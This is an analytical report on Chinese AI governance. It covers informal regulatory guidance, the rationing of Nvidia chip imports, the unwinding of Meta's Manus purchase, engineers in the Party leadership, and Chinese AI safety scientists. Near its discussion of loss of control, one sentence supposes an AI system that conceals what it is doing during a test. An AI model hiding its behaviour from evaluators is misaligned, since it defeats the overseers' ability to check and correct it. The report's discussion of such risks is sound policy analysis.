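Informal guidance is an instruction that an official gives orally or in private. Chinese regulators have long used it with banks and call it "window guidance" (窗口指导). An official might call an executive to a meeting and suggest that the company postpone a purchase. The company usually complies, because it will need the agency's approval for other things and has no document to challenge. The agency can later withdraw the instruction without admitting that it existed.

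This flexibility helps a government that is negotiating with Washington or unsure how many chips its own industry can make. It also means outsiders have to rely on unnamed sources, who may have heard only part of what an official said.

In late April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told the AI start-ups Moonshot AI and StepFun to reject American money unless the government explicitly approved it. Regulators had decided on similar limits for ByteDance, according to the Bloomberg story, which ran in the Miami Herald. An NDRC spokesman, Li Chao, later told a press conference, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment" (Deng, *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*).

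Both accounts can be true, because Li denied that there was a ban on foreign investment, while Bloomberg had described an approval requirement for American investment. A start-up may still turn down American money to avoid having to ask the NDRC first.

Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026) describes how companies consult regulators privately before a formal review, while they are still designing a deal, and change or drop the deal if the reaction is bad. The number of deals China has formally blocked is therefore a poor measure of how many it has stopped.

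### From the H20 to the H200

The restrictions on Nvidia began publicly on 31 July 2025, when the CAC summoned the company over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The CAC cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors". Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. The summons did not ban purchases of the H20, but it signalled to any Chinese company about to order the chip that the internet regulator had doubts about it.

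Over the following months, press reports citing unnamed people said the CAC and other agencies were privately telling companies to avoid Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026, similar reports said customs officials were barring the more powerful H200. The exact wording of these instructions is unknown, and officials could have changed them several times.

By then Washington was more willing than Beijing to allow Nvidia chip sales to China. Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the United States later approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The companies still needed Beijing's permission to import the chips.

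The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August 2026, under import licences that the Chinese authorities granted case by case. American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but each had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. These figures come from unnamed sources in a Reuters report, which Sen summarises in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*. Smaller numbers had reached customers through intermediaries.

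The table gives the better-documented steps and leaves out the private instructions reported in between.

| Date | Step | Chinese agency | Public? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Summons to Nvidia over the H20 | CAC | Yes, but not a purchase ban | Official statement |
| August 2026 | First H200 deliveries, under individual import licences | Not named | No published rule known | Press report |
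| Early November 2026 | No permission for large-scale H200 imports | Not named | No | Unnamed people, through Reuters |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China | None; a company decision | Yes, without a reason | Nvidia's interim chief executive |

The figure of 600,000 may be too high. Nvidia reported US$2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be only US$4,000 each, at a time when a server with eight H200s sold in China for about US$900,000. The figure is too high unless Nvidia recorded many of the sales in other quarters or has not yet counted many of the chips as sold.

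It is also unclear how much Beijing influenced Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s to China, because either Beijing or Washington could have made the trade unattractive. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said China had already largely refused to accept the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But the day before the announcement, the Trump administration had tightened scrutiny of chip exports. Nvidia was also setting up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

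### One chip policy or several?

Chinese developers wanted the chips. The price of an H200 server had roughly tripled in the year to late October. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, for over US$35 billion. But China's planners want a guaranteed market for domestic chips, in line with Xi's call in April 2025 for hardware under Chinese control.

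The disagreement documented in the November reports is between companies and the government, which the reports call only "Beijing" or "mainland authorities". The stop-and-start pattern of the restrictions would also fit a dispute between rival agencies over these two aims, with one defending the developers and another the chip makers, but the reports do not identify an agency that wanted the chips let in.

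The same officials could also hold both aims. American controls on advanced memory and chipmaking equipment limit how many good AI chips China can produce, so a complete ban on imports would slow its best AI companies, while unlimited imports would take customers away from Chinese chip makers. The sensible compromise is to ration imports, letting the largest companies have a few thousand H200s in China and use the rest in data centres abroad, which is roughly how the August licences worked.

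The restrictions therefore look more like one policy that officials kept adjusting than like agencies working against each other, though the evidence is thin. Proof that one agency had licensed chips that another then held at the border would suggest conflict, as would a leaked instruction from one ministry that contradicted another's.

The public evidence does not show who drafted or approved the policy. It does show that permission from Washington is not enough to open the Chinese market, and that Beijing can make even ByteDance and Tencent go without chips they want. In July 2025, an outsider could have inferred from the summons that buying Nvidia chips had become politically risky, but could not have predicted from it alone that the government would later ration a much better chip.

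### How China stopped a sale in Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as sorting job applications or analysing a market. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and launched the product in March 2025. A few months later the company moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, and completed the purchase early in 2026. The companies never disclosed the price, which the press put at US$2–3 billion.

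The commerce ministry opened the public part of the review on 8 January 2026. It said it would work with other departments to check whether the sale complied with laws on export controls, technology trade and overseas investment, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. Later that month regulators widened the investigation to tax and cross-border currency flows, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *China Deepens Review of Meta’s Landmark $2 Billion Manus Buyout* (2026).

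In March the NDRC called two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The competition regulator also took part in the review, according to The Irish Times' *China blocks Meta’s $2bn purchase of AI group Manus* (2026).

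Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the 27 April decision prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The order came from the office that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The NDRC houses this office and leads the review system jointly with the commerce ministry, according to the American law firm WilmerHale (2020), which compares the system to CFIUS, the US committee on foreign investment.

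A Chinese regulator had thus cancelled an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. The order does not explain how Chinese law applied, but Chambers, a legal publisher, has an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer who reconstructs the argument:

1. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", so a purchase abroad can count.
2. The review rules apply when a foreign investor gains control of a business in fields such as key technologies or important internet services.
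3. The order refers to a "project" and not to a company. This let officials treat the early research in Beijing, the team and the Singapore company as one continuous business.
4. If the parties have already completed a prohibited investment, they must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. They cannot appeal.

An investor with less than half the shares can count as controlling a company under the rules if it has a strong influence on the company's staff or technology, as Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal*. The parties may not go ahead with an investment during a review, according to a translation of the rules by Baker McKenzie (2021). Since Meta had completed its purchase, either the security review started afterwards or Meta did not wait for it. Meta said that the deal complied fully with the law.

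Many lawyers and policy watchers had expected China to use export controls. It may not have done so because its list of restricted technologies covers AI less fully than people assume. For example, the list covers speech recognition and AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities. It is unclear whether any of Manus's technology met that condition. A security review avoided that problem, and the government could conclude it without publishing reasons or defending the decision in court. No official has explained the choice, so this explanation is inferred from the rules.

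### Who wanted the sale stopped

Shortly after Meta announced the deal, the National Security Commission, a Party body that Xi leads, reportedly called it a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. The ministries began their reviews after this assessment. The commission's reported role is the most important claim about the decision and one of the hardest to check. The Financial Times attributed it to two people who learned of the assessment later, according to OODA Loop's *Inside China’s probe of Meta’s ‘conspiratorial’ $2bn Manus deal*.

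If the report is right, a body under Xi put the matter on the agenda, and the agencies then looked for a law they could apply. The commerce ministry named several kinds of law in its January statement without choosing one, which is consistent with this account. But a trade law expert, Cui Fan, had already called publicly for an investigation, so the ministry also had a reason to act without instructions from above.

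The leadership may not have decided on a complete ban at the start. Before the order, the parties were negotiating over possible concessions, including the founders' departure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. Either the outcome was still open in the spring, or the companies' negotiators did not know it had already been decided.

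Some officials worried that harsh measures would frighten the technology sector. The ban went ahead, but the government tried to reassure companies afterwards. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, published a commentary whose title denied that the decision prohibited AI companies from going abroad. The commentary also named Meta, which the official notice had not. Li Chao of the NDRC promised that China's door would open wider.

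The NDRC and the commerce ministry lead the review system together, so the NDRC's signature does not prove that it overruled the ministry. It is not public who gave the final approval. But the case shows that the security authorities' objections outweighed officials' concern for investor confidence, and that moving to Singapore did not free the company from Beijing's control. The government probably gained more leverage from the two founders' inability to leave China than from any legal argument.

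### How the early reports held up

On the day of the order, a person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was "more about verbal warnings", because a completed deal is hard to undo. But the Wall Street Journal later reported that Beijing had set an unpublished deadline of several weeks for the parties to restore the Chinese assets and remove transferred data and technology from Meta's systems. Former investors, including Tencent, planned to cooperate.

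Manus told users on 11 August that it was separating from Meta, and announced on 1 September that it was independent again, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. In Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante*, the French news agency AFP called the separation an unprecedented dismantling of a completed AI deal. Later in September, Manus began hiring a team to build products for China, a market it had abandoned, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has given up everything it learned from Manus.

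| Early claim or expectation | What happened later |
|---|---|
| China would use export controls against the Manus sale | Wrong: it used a foreign investment security review |
| Investigators were examining tax and currency flows | Unconfirmed: the authorities announced no finding |
| The NDRC questioned the founders about foreign investment rules | Consistent with the final order |
| The Manus order was mainly a warning | Wrong: Manus and Meta separated within about four months |
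| Agencies told start-ups to refuse American money without approval | Disputed: the NDRC denied a broader claim |
| H200 chips had finally reached China | Right but incomplete: the authorities still withheld permission for large-scale imports |

Six claims are too few to calculate an error rate. Both claims that proved wrong were predictions of what officials would do, while reports of specific events, such as the founders' meeting at the NDRC, held up better. But Bloomberg correctly warned in January that regulators might unwind the deal.

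The March report was the most useful source for outsiders following the Manus case, because it identified the agency and the area of law behind the final order a month in advance. The commerce ministry's January statement was more authoritative, but the laws it listed suggested a different legal tool from the one eventually used.

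## Engineers and scientists in the leadership

The officials who ration Nvidia chips are mostly unnamed, but the careers of the leaders above them are public. Several leaders worked on weapons, spacecraft or nuclear safety before entering politics. Some foreign writers conclude that engineers run China and that this explains its technology policy. The Heritage Foundation's *The Life of the Party*, for example, accuses Xi of "stacking the Politburo with scientists and engineers" to close the technology gap with the United States.

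The engineers in China's leadership are fairly easy to count, although the total depends on how "engineer" is defined. It is much harder to show that their training changes what the government does about AI.

### Rise, decline and return

The most widely used figures come from the political scientist Cheng Li. His *Chinese Technocrats 2.0* (2022) defines a technocrat as a leader who trained in engineering or natural science and has also worked in a technical profession. The definition excludes economists and engineering graduates who never practised.

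By this definition, only one State Council minister was a technocrat in 1982. Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, wanted engineers in government, and by the turn of the century technocrats made up 70 percent of ministers and 77 percent of provincial governors. Every member of the Politburo Standing Committees chosen in 1997 and 2002 had trained as an engineer.

| Party Congress | Technocrats among full Central Committee members | Technocrats in the Politburo | Count by |
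|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 2% | Not given | Li |
| 1997 | Over half | Not given | Li |
| 2002 | 44.9% | 18 of 24 | Li |
| 2007 | 31.3% | 13 of 25 | Li |
| 2012 | 21.5% | 4 of 25 | Li |
| 2017 | 17.6% | 2 of 25 | Li |
| 2022 | 69 of 205 (34%) | 8 of 24 | MacroPolo |

Li attributes much of the decline to Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, who promoted officials from the Communist Youth League, many of whom had studied law, management or Party affairs. MacroPolo's *The Return of The Technocrats in Chinese Politics* (2022) adds that there were fewer engineers to choose from, because many officials of that generation had missed university during the Cultural Revolution. The next generation studied in the reform years, so some of the recovery under Xi would probably have happened under any leader.

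The figures for 2022 come from *Nanometers over GDP* (2023), by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute. MacroPolo defines technocrats as people who trained and worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This is close to Li's definition, but Li's counts for 2017 are lower. MacroPolo reports that the number of technocrats in the Politburo doubled from 2017 to reach eight, which implies four in 2017, while Li found two. It also reports a 35 percent rise in the Central Committee, which implies about 51 technocrats in 2017, or a quarter of the full members, compared with Li's 17.6 percent. Part of the jump in the last row of the table therefore comes from the change of source. MacroPolo's figures alone still show a return of technocrats, but a smaller one than the table suggests.

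Other authors use "technocrat" differently. Yu (2023), in *China's new scientists*, counts five "prominent scientists" in the 2022 Politburo and says "economic technocrats" had long dominated that body. Lam (2022), in *The 20th Party Congress*, finds almost no technocrats, meaning people with experience in finance and economics, among Xi's choices. By Li's definition, the Standing Committee has one technocrat, Ding Xuexiang. It would have three if a first degree were enough, because Xi studied chemical engineering and Premier Li Qiang studied agricultural machinery.

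In 2002, it was fair to say that engineers ran China. In 2022, technocrats held a third of the Politburo's seats, less than half their share in 2002.

### What the leaders studied

Today's technocrats are more specialised than earlier ones, many of whom were hydraulic or electrical engineers. Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders* describes five of the 13 newcomers to the 2022 Politburo as having come from the military industries: Zhang Guoqing, Yuan Jiajun, Li Ganjie, Ma Xingrui and Liu Guozhong. The table adds the other officials with technical training who matter most for AI.

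| Official | Training | Technical career | Political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chemical engineering; later a doctorate in law | None | General Secretary |
| Ding Xuexiang | Forging technology | 17 years at a materials research institute in Shanghai | Executive Vice Premier; director of the CSTC |
| Zhang Guoqing | Military technology | Over 25 years at the arms maker Norinco, which he came to lead | Vice Premier for industry |
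| Yin Hejun | Electronics | Researcher, later a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Science minister |
| Huang Ru | Microelectronics | Chip researcher and academician | NDRC vice-chair |
| Yuan Jiajun | Aerospace engineering | Led the Shenzhou spacecraft missions, including China's first crewed flight | Party secretary of Chongqing from 2022 |
| Li Ganjie | Nuclear reactor engineering | Headed the nuclear safety regulator | Head of Party personnel, 2023–2025 |
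| Liu Guozhong | Design of artillery fuzes | Brief | Vice Premier from 2023 |
| Ma Xingrui | Aerospace engineering | Ran the main state space company | Party secretary of Xinjiang until 2025; expelled in 2026 |
| Chen Jining | Environmental engineering | Ten years in Britain, including a doctorate at Imperial College | Party secretary of Shanghai; under investigation |

Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026), a report on a conference that January, supports Sheehan's account of Ding's position by naming him as director of the CSTC. Yin was still science minister in late September, when he called for wider use of AI in research, according to Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026).

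No Politburo member in the table worked on machine learning, the method behind modern AI. Experience in metal forging or spaceflight teaches a lot about managing large technical projects, but not about how language models behave. Officials whose expertise is closer to AI hold lower posts. They include Huang Ru, who understands the chips that AI runs on; Wu Zhaohui, the AI scientist at the 2023 British summit; and Huai Jinpeng, a computer scientist who became education minister in 2021. The Asia Society's mid-2026 briefing calls this mismatch the "expertise-authority gap" and finds a version of it in Washington too.

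MIIT no longer fits the pattern. Jin Zhuanglong, its minister at the time of the 2022 Congress, came from the aerospace industry. Li Lecheng, who succeeded him in 2025, had been governor of Liaoning, a northeastern province, and had worked mainly in local government.

### The purge of technical officials

Xi's anti-corruption campaign has removed many of the officials whose rise the 2022 studies described. The Party expelled Ma in July 2026. Xinhua's *Ma Xingrui expelled from CPC, public office* (2026) lists bribery, trading power for sex and money, and letting relatives profit from his position.

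Lianhe Zaobao's *刘建超、钟绍军等33人被开除党籍 李云泽被撤销党内职务* reports that the authorities removed Jin as MIIT's Party secretary in February 2025, did not confirm that he had broken Party rules until the October 2026 meeting, and have still not said what he did. An outsider relying on official announcements would have waited 20 months for this partial explanation of his removal.

The officials expelled at that meeting also include Lei Fanpei, who managed the office of the Party commission for military-civil fusion, and former heads of state companies that make spacecraft, missiles, warships and nuclear reactors. Their former posts are listed in ANI's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens*, which relied on The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Party, but the names match those in the official communique. In March 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed from its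 roster Liu Guozhi, who had led the military's science and technology commission until 2021.

Two of the seven Politburo engineers in the table, Ma and Chen, have been purged or placed under investigation, compared with two of the other 17 members chosen in 2022, both generals. These numbers are too small to show that Xi has turned against engineers. Outlook India's *China Ousts Former Politburo Member Ma Xingrui in Fresh Anti-Corruption Crackdown* links Ma's fall to wider scrutiny of the defence and aerospace sectors, where huge secret contracts create opportunities for bribery. Xi recruited heavily from both sectors, so an investigation of weapons procurement was likely to reach some of his appointees.

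The purge shows that technical skill does not protect officials from removal. It has also quickly made lists of China's technocrats outdated, and some articles from 2022 and 2023 include people who have since been purged.

### The "engineering state"

Dan Wang's book *Breakneck* (2025) makes the best-known argument that engineers shape Chinese policy. Wang, a technology analyst who lived in China for several years, calls China an "engineering state", which tries to solve problems by building, and the United States a "lawyerly society", which is better at blocking things. In his account, Chinese leaders also treat society as something to engineer. His examples include the one-child policy, which a missile scientist's population projections helped to justify, and the Covid-19 lockdowns.

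Much of China's AI policy looks like the work of a government run by engineers. It sets numerical targets for AI adoption and pass marks for chatbots, whereas a government run by lawyers might have started with a general AI law.

But the dates of Wang's two examples do not fit the idea that leaders' own degrees are the cause. China adopted the one-child policy around 1980, when technocrats were almost absent from the leadership. It imposed the lockdowns under the Politburo chosen in 2017, which had only two technocrats by Li's count. A better version of the argument is that planning agencies, large state companies and technical advisers can keep a government thinking like an engineer whoever sits in the Politburo. This may well be right, but it gives an observer little reason to study the leaders' degrees.

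MacroPolo makes the narrower claim that leaders with technical training should be better at recognising which technologies and companies are worth backing. This is easier to check, and MacroPolo offers two kinds of evidence for it.

Three-quarters of the provincial technocrats who were full members of the Central Committee kept their seats at the 2022 Congress, compared with a third of the non-technocrats. This suggests that Xi values technocrats, but it doesn't show whether they govern differently. Age may also explain part of the gap. The five military-industrial newcomers to the Politburo were on average five years younger than the other members, and younger officials are less likely to be due for retirement.

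MacroPolo also cites two provincial cases. In Hunan, the aerospace veteran Xu Dazhe became governor in 2016 and promoted the use of China's satellite navigation system in farming, transport and postal delivery. But Beijing had chosen Hunan as a demonstration area for the system three years before it sent Xu there, so the policy may have led to the appointment.

In Liaoning, the central and provincial governments backed the robot maker Siasun, whose patents per yuan of research spending rose. Zhang Guoqing, the province's party secretary from 2020, championed the company and then joined the Politburo. But MIIT had already set up a national robotics centre around Siasun in 2018, and MacroPolo does not compare the company with similar firms in provinces not led by technocrats. A convincing study would follow many provinces through changes of leader and check whether spending shifted when an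 engineer replaced a non-engineer, or vice versa.

AI offers a rough test of MacroPolo's claim. By 2023, 25 of China's 31 provinces had a technocrat as party secretary or governor, up from 11 in 2017. If technical training made leaders more selective, the provinces should have become less likely to copy one another. Yet Xi was still complaining about duplicated AI projects in 2025 and 2026. The duplication might have been worse under leaders without technical training, and some of the 25 provinces have since changed leaders. Still, the incentive to follow Beijing's signals seems to have influenced provincial leaders more than their training did.

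### Loyalty, timing and words

The Asia Society's study of the five newcomers describes them as highly accomplished engineers and managers, but says political loyalty matters more than skill for promotion. Loyalty and skill are also hard to separate, because military engineering schools investigate applicants' political backgrounds and the defence companies screen graduates again. A career in rockets is therefore partly evidence of political reliability, and Xi may have promoted the five because the system had already vetted them.

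Another explanation is personal networks. The South China Morning Post's *Chen Xi* attributes the new technocracy to Chen Xi, a former head of Party personnel who studied with Xi Jinping at Tsinghua University. Tsinghua is strong in engineering, so a leader who promoted people from his old university would promote many engineers without intending to. This cannot explain the promotions of Ma or Yuan, who did not study there.

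Xi has also become more careful about granting rank. When Zhang Shengmin became vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission in October 2025, he did not receive the Politburo seat that normally comes with the post. The analyst Wang Shengyu, in *How Xi Jinping withholds promotions and power*, took this as a sign that Xi wanted to check officials' loyalty before giving them full status. Zhang got the seat a year later, which fits that reading.

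The timing of AI policy also counts against the claim that engineers in the leadership drive it. China adopted its most ambitious AI plan in 2017, when technocrats' representation at the top was near its low point. The Politburo Standing Committee that approved the plan had one technocrat by Li's definition, Yu Zhengsheng, and the full Politburo had four. But technical people were common at lower levels. Academicians proposed the research programme, and the science minister, Wan Gang, was a car engineer who was not a Party member. MacroPolo calls him the "quintessential technocrat leader". This supports the idea that scientists and engineers influence policy from below.

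Two tours in November 2026 provide a small piece of further evidence for this. He Lifeng, who has a doctorate in economics, toured laboratories and factories in Beijing and called for closer integration of scientific and industrial innovation. Five days later Zhang Guoqing, the former arms executive, finished a similar tour of Shanghai and made the same call in nearly the same words. Only the economist mentioned AI and computing networks and asked officials to balance innovation with preventing risk, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses integration of sci-tech and industrial innovation* (2026). Zhang spoke more about materials, components and traditional industries, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses sustained improvement in industrial innovation capacity* (2026).

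Outsiders can't tell from two readouts what either man thinks, and both were using the Party's current phrases. But the readouts show why an outsider should look at an official's portfolio before his degree. Zhang has to keep factories competitive, and the other man has to find money for computing networks.

Leaders' technical training probably matters most in details that rarely become public. A vice-chair of the NDRC who has designed transistors can tell when a chip company is exaggerating, and a minister who has run a laboratory knows which research targets are impossible. Such knowledge could change which projects the state funds without changing the direction of policy, but there is little evidence for even this effect.

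### Would an engineer worry about loss of control?

Some observers infer from the leaders' technical training how they will react to warnings about losing control of AI. The same training can support opposite predictions, which is a reason to distrust the inference.

Nuclear and aerospace engineers learn that complex systems fail in ways their designers did not expect. Li Ganjie spent a year at France's nuclear safety institute and later ran China's nuclear safety regulator, so he probably accepts that a dangerous technology needs independent inspection. Ding Xuexiang used an engineering analogy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, comparing AI safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. The analogy is weak evidence of his own views, because it requires no engineering training and he was addressing foreign executives and politicians.

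Engineers might instead dismiss the danger. People who have made rockets fly may assume that enough testing can make any machine work as intended. That assumption is less safe for a language model, which learns its behaviour from data rather than following a specification that engineers wrote line by line. The political scientist Chen Gang, whom Li quotes, expects technocrats' careers to reinforce their belief that applied science determines the regime's strength and the country's competitiveness. Someone who believes this might accept more risk to avoid falling behind.

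Neither argument has much evidence from AI itself. Xi, who raised loss of control in his July 2026 speech, never worked as an engineer. Some scientists who advise the government have warned about the danger for years, but they do so as AI specialists and hold no political office. Whom a leader has listened to, and what he has asked his staff to do about the danger, are better evidence of his views than an aerospace degree.

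Better evidence would be a technical official describing a particular failure, such as a system that conceals what it is doing during a test, and assigning an agency to look for it. Those actions would show understanding regardless of what the official had studied.

### The 2027 Congress

The Party will choose new leaders at its 21st Congress in the second half of 2027. Most analysts expect Xi, who will be 74, to win a fourth term, according to The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*. Only 279 of the 376 people named to the Central Committee in 2022, including non-voting alternates, attended the October 2026 meeting. Chen Gang estimates that the Party has expelled about a fifth of the full members, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*.

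Xi will therefore have many seats to fill, and MacroPolo predicted in 2023 that provincial technocrats who delivered technological results would be on a fast track to promotion in 2027. That forecast now looks less likely to come true. Ma and Chen Jining had the kind of career it described, and Xi may be warier of candidates from the defence industries. The rules for choosing the Congress's 2,360 delegates also put politics first. HeadTopics' *시진핑, 2027년 당대회서 4연임 유력…중국 권력 구조 변화* reports that candidates who fail the political assessment are excluded regardless of their other results.

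Age could still help the engineers. The Diplomat's *China’s Political Calendar as a Guide to Leadership Succession* (2025) points out that Ding is the only member of the Standing Committee born after the 1950s. Zhang Guoqing was born in 1964. Cai Qi, the reported head of the cyberspace commission, and He Lifeng, the main economic negotiator with Washington, were both born in 1955. By the old convention, leaders aged 68 or older retire at a Party Congress, so Cai and He would leave while the two engineers could stay. Xi has already broken the convention for himself and others, so this is only a possibility.

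Ding is also the member outsiders most often mention as a possible successor to Xi. The China scholar Xulio Ríos calls him a figure to watch but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him, according to El Espectador's *Las sillas vacías en China*. Promoting Ding would move someone who has overseen national science policy closer to the top, but it would not necessarily show a preference for engineers, since he was Xi's chief of staff before he took charge of science.

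The most important personnel decisions for AI will be who chairs the cyberspace and science commissions, and the Party may not announce either. It will publish the Politburo list as soon as the Congress ends, but the legislature will not appoint the new vice premiers and ministers until the following March. Analysts may therefore know how many engineers are on the Politburo for months before they learn which of them, if any, is responsible for AI.

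## The safety association and the risk framework

Since about 2020, several senior Chinese scientists have warned publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of their language has since appeared in official documents, and in February 2025 they gained an organisation to represent China abroad, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Observers still disagree about whether China's leaders share the scientists' fears or mean something else by "AI safety".

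### The scientists who have access

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the most eminent of them. He spent 30 years at American universities, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work there, and returned to China in 2004. Xi sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech.

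Xue Lan, a policy scholar at the same university, has the best-documented access to officials. He advises the State Council and chairs the expert committee on AI governance that MOST set up. The foreign ministry also relies heavily on outside experts such as those at his institute, according to the Asia Society. In October 2023 Xue and Yao co-wrote a paper with two foreign AI pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warning that unchecked AI progress could end in human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024).

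Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term. MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, quotes his briefing in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zeng also signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments, according to an earlier edition of the report. He now directs a safety institute that the Beijing city government set up in September 2024.

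Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits his laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. It is more critical of SafeWork-R1, which Zhou presents as safe by design, because the model's training does not obviously differ from ordinary methods.

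Other scientists with access to China's leaders are less alarmed, or less consistent. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argued that a system able to keep improving itself would bring catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. But at the 2024 Shanghai conference he called AGI a distant possibility. He gave the lecture three years before the paper, so the paper doesn't show what he told the Politburo.

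Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines in public, which makes their statements harder to interpret. Logogram suspects that some of them talk about AI safety partly to join an international circle of far-sighted thinkers. But many of the speeches it examined were given in Chinese, at events in China, and were not publicized abroad. Such speeches would be a poor way to mislead foreigners, so most of these experts probably mean what they say. It is harder to tell whether the leaders agree with them.

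### The Party's call for oversight

Xi has used language similar to the scientists' about human control of AI. In September 2021, Xue's committee published ethical norms that called for keeping AI "always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a short statement of China's principles for other countries, used almost the same words. But Xi may have meant something different, since Sheehan thinks the leaders' earlier calls for "controllable" AI were mainly about national security and Chinese control of the technology.

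In July 2024, the Central Committee issued a more authoritative text at its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy roughly every five years. The official English version of the decision calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, points out that the official translators rendered anquan as "safety", where earlier ones had often written "security".

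The clause set off a debate abroad about whether Xi had come to share the scientists' fears. Because it does not name any danger, both sides had to argue from its context.

Sheehan concluded from the clause's placement that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind rather than censorship. The clause is in a section on national security, under public safety, near passages on food and drug safety, biological threats and disaster relief. The decision covers content produced by generative AI in a separate section.

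Official commentary on the clause was inconsistent. One explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in the People's Daily called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models under control, which is much closer to what the scientists wanted. But a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote it, so it is weak evidence of what anyone in the Politburo thought.

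A Party study guide said that development must not sacrifice safety. Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. They therefore probably accepted the general message, but this does not show that Xi wrote or chose the sentences on AI.

Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, discussed the decision in an interview with Xinhua that August and promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the misuse he wanted to prevent was fake information, leaks of personal information and intellectual property violations. His agency writes most of China's binding AI rules, so his list is a better guide than the newspaper article to what the Party's instruction would mean in practice. In 2024 an outsider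 could have concluded that the leaders saw AI as a possible cause of public emergencies, but not that they expected it to escape human control.

### How China got a safety association

CnAISDA grew out of China's wish to join an international network of AI safety institutes. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced government institutes that would test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The Biden administration was due to host the network's first meeting a year later. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Several Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one.

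Some of the campaign took place in public. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. Beijing and Shanghai set up local institutes, and several websites appeared that claimed to represent China's AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues interpret these moves as rival bids to become the national institute.

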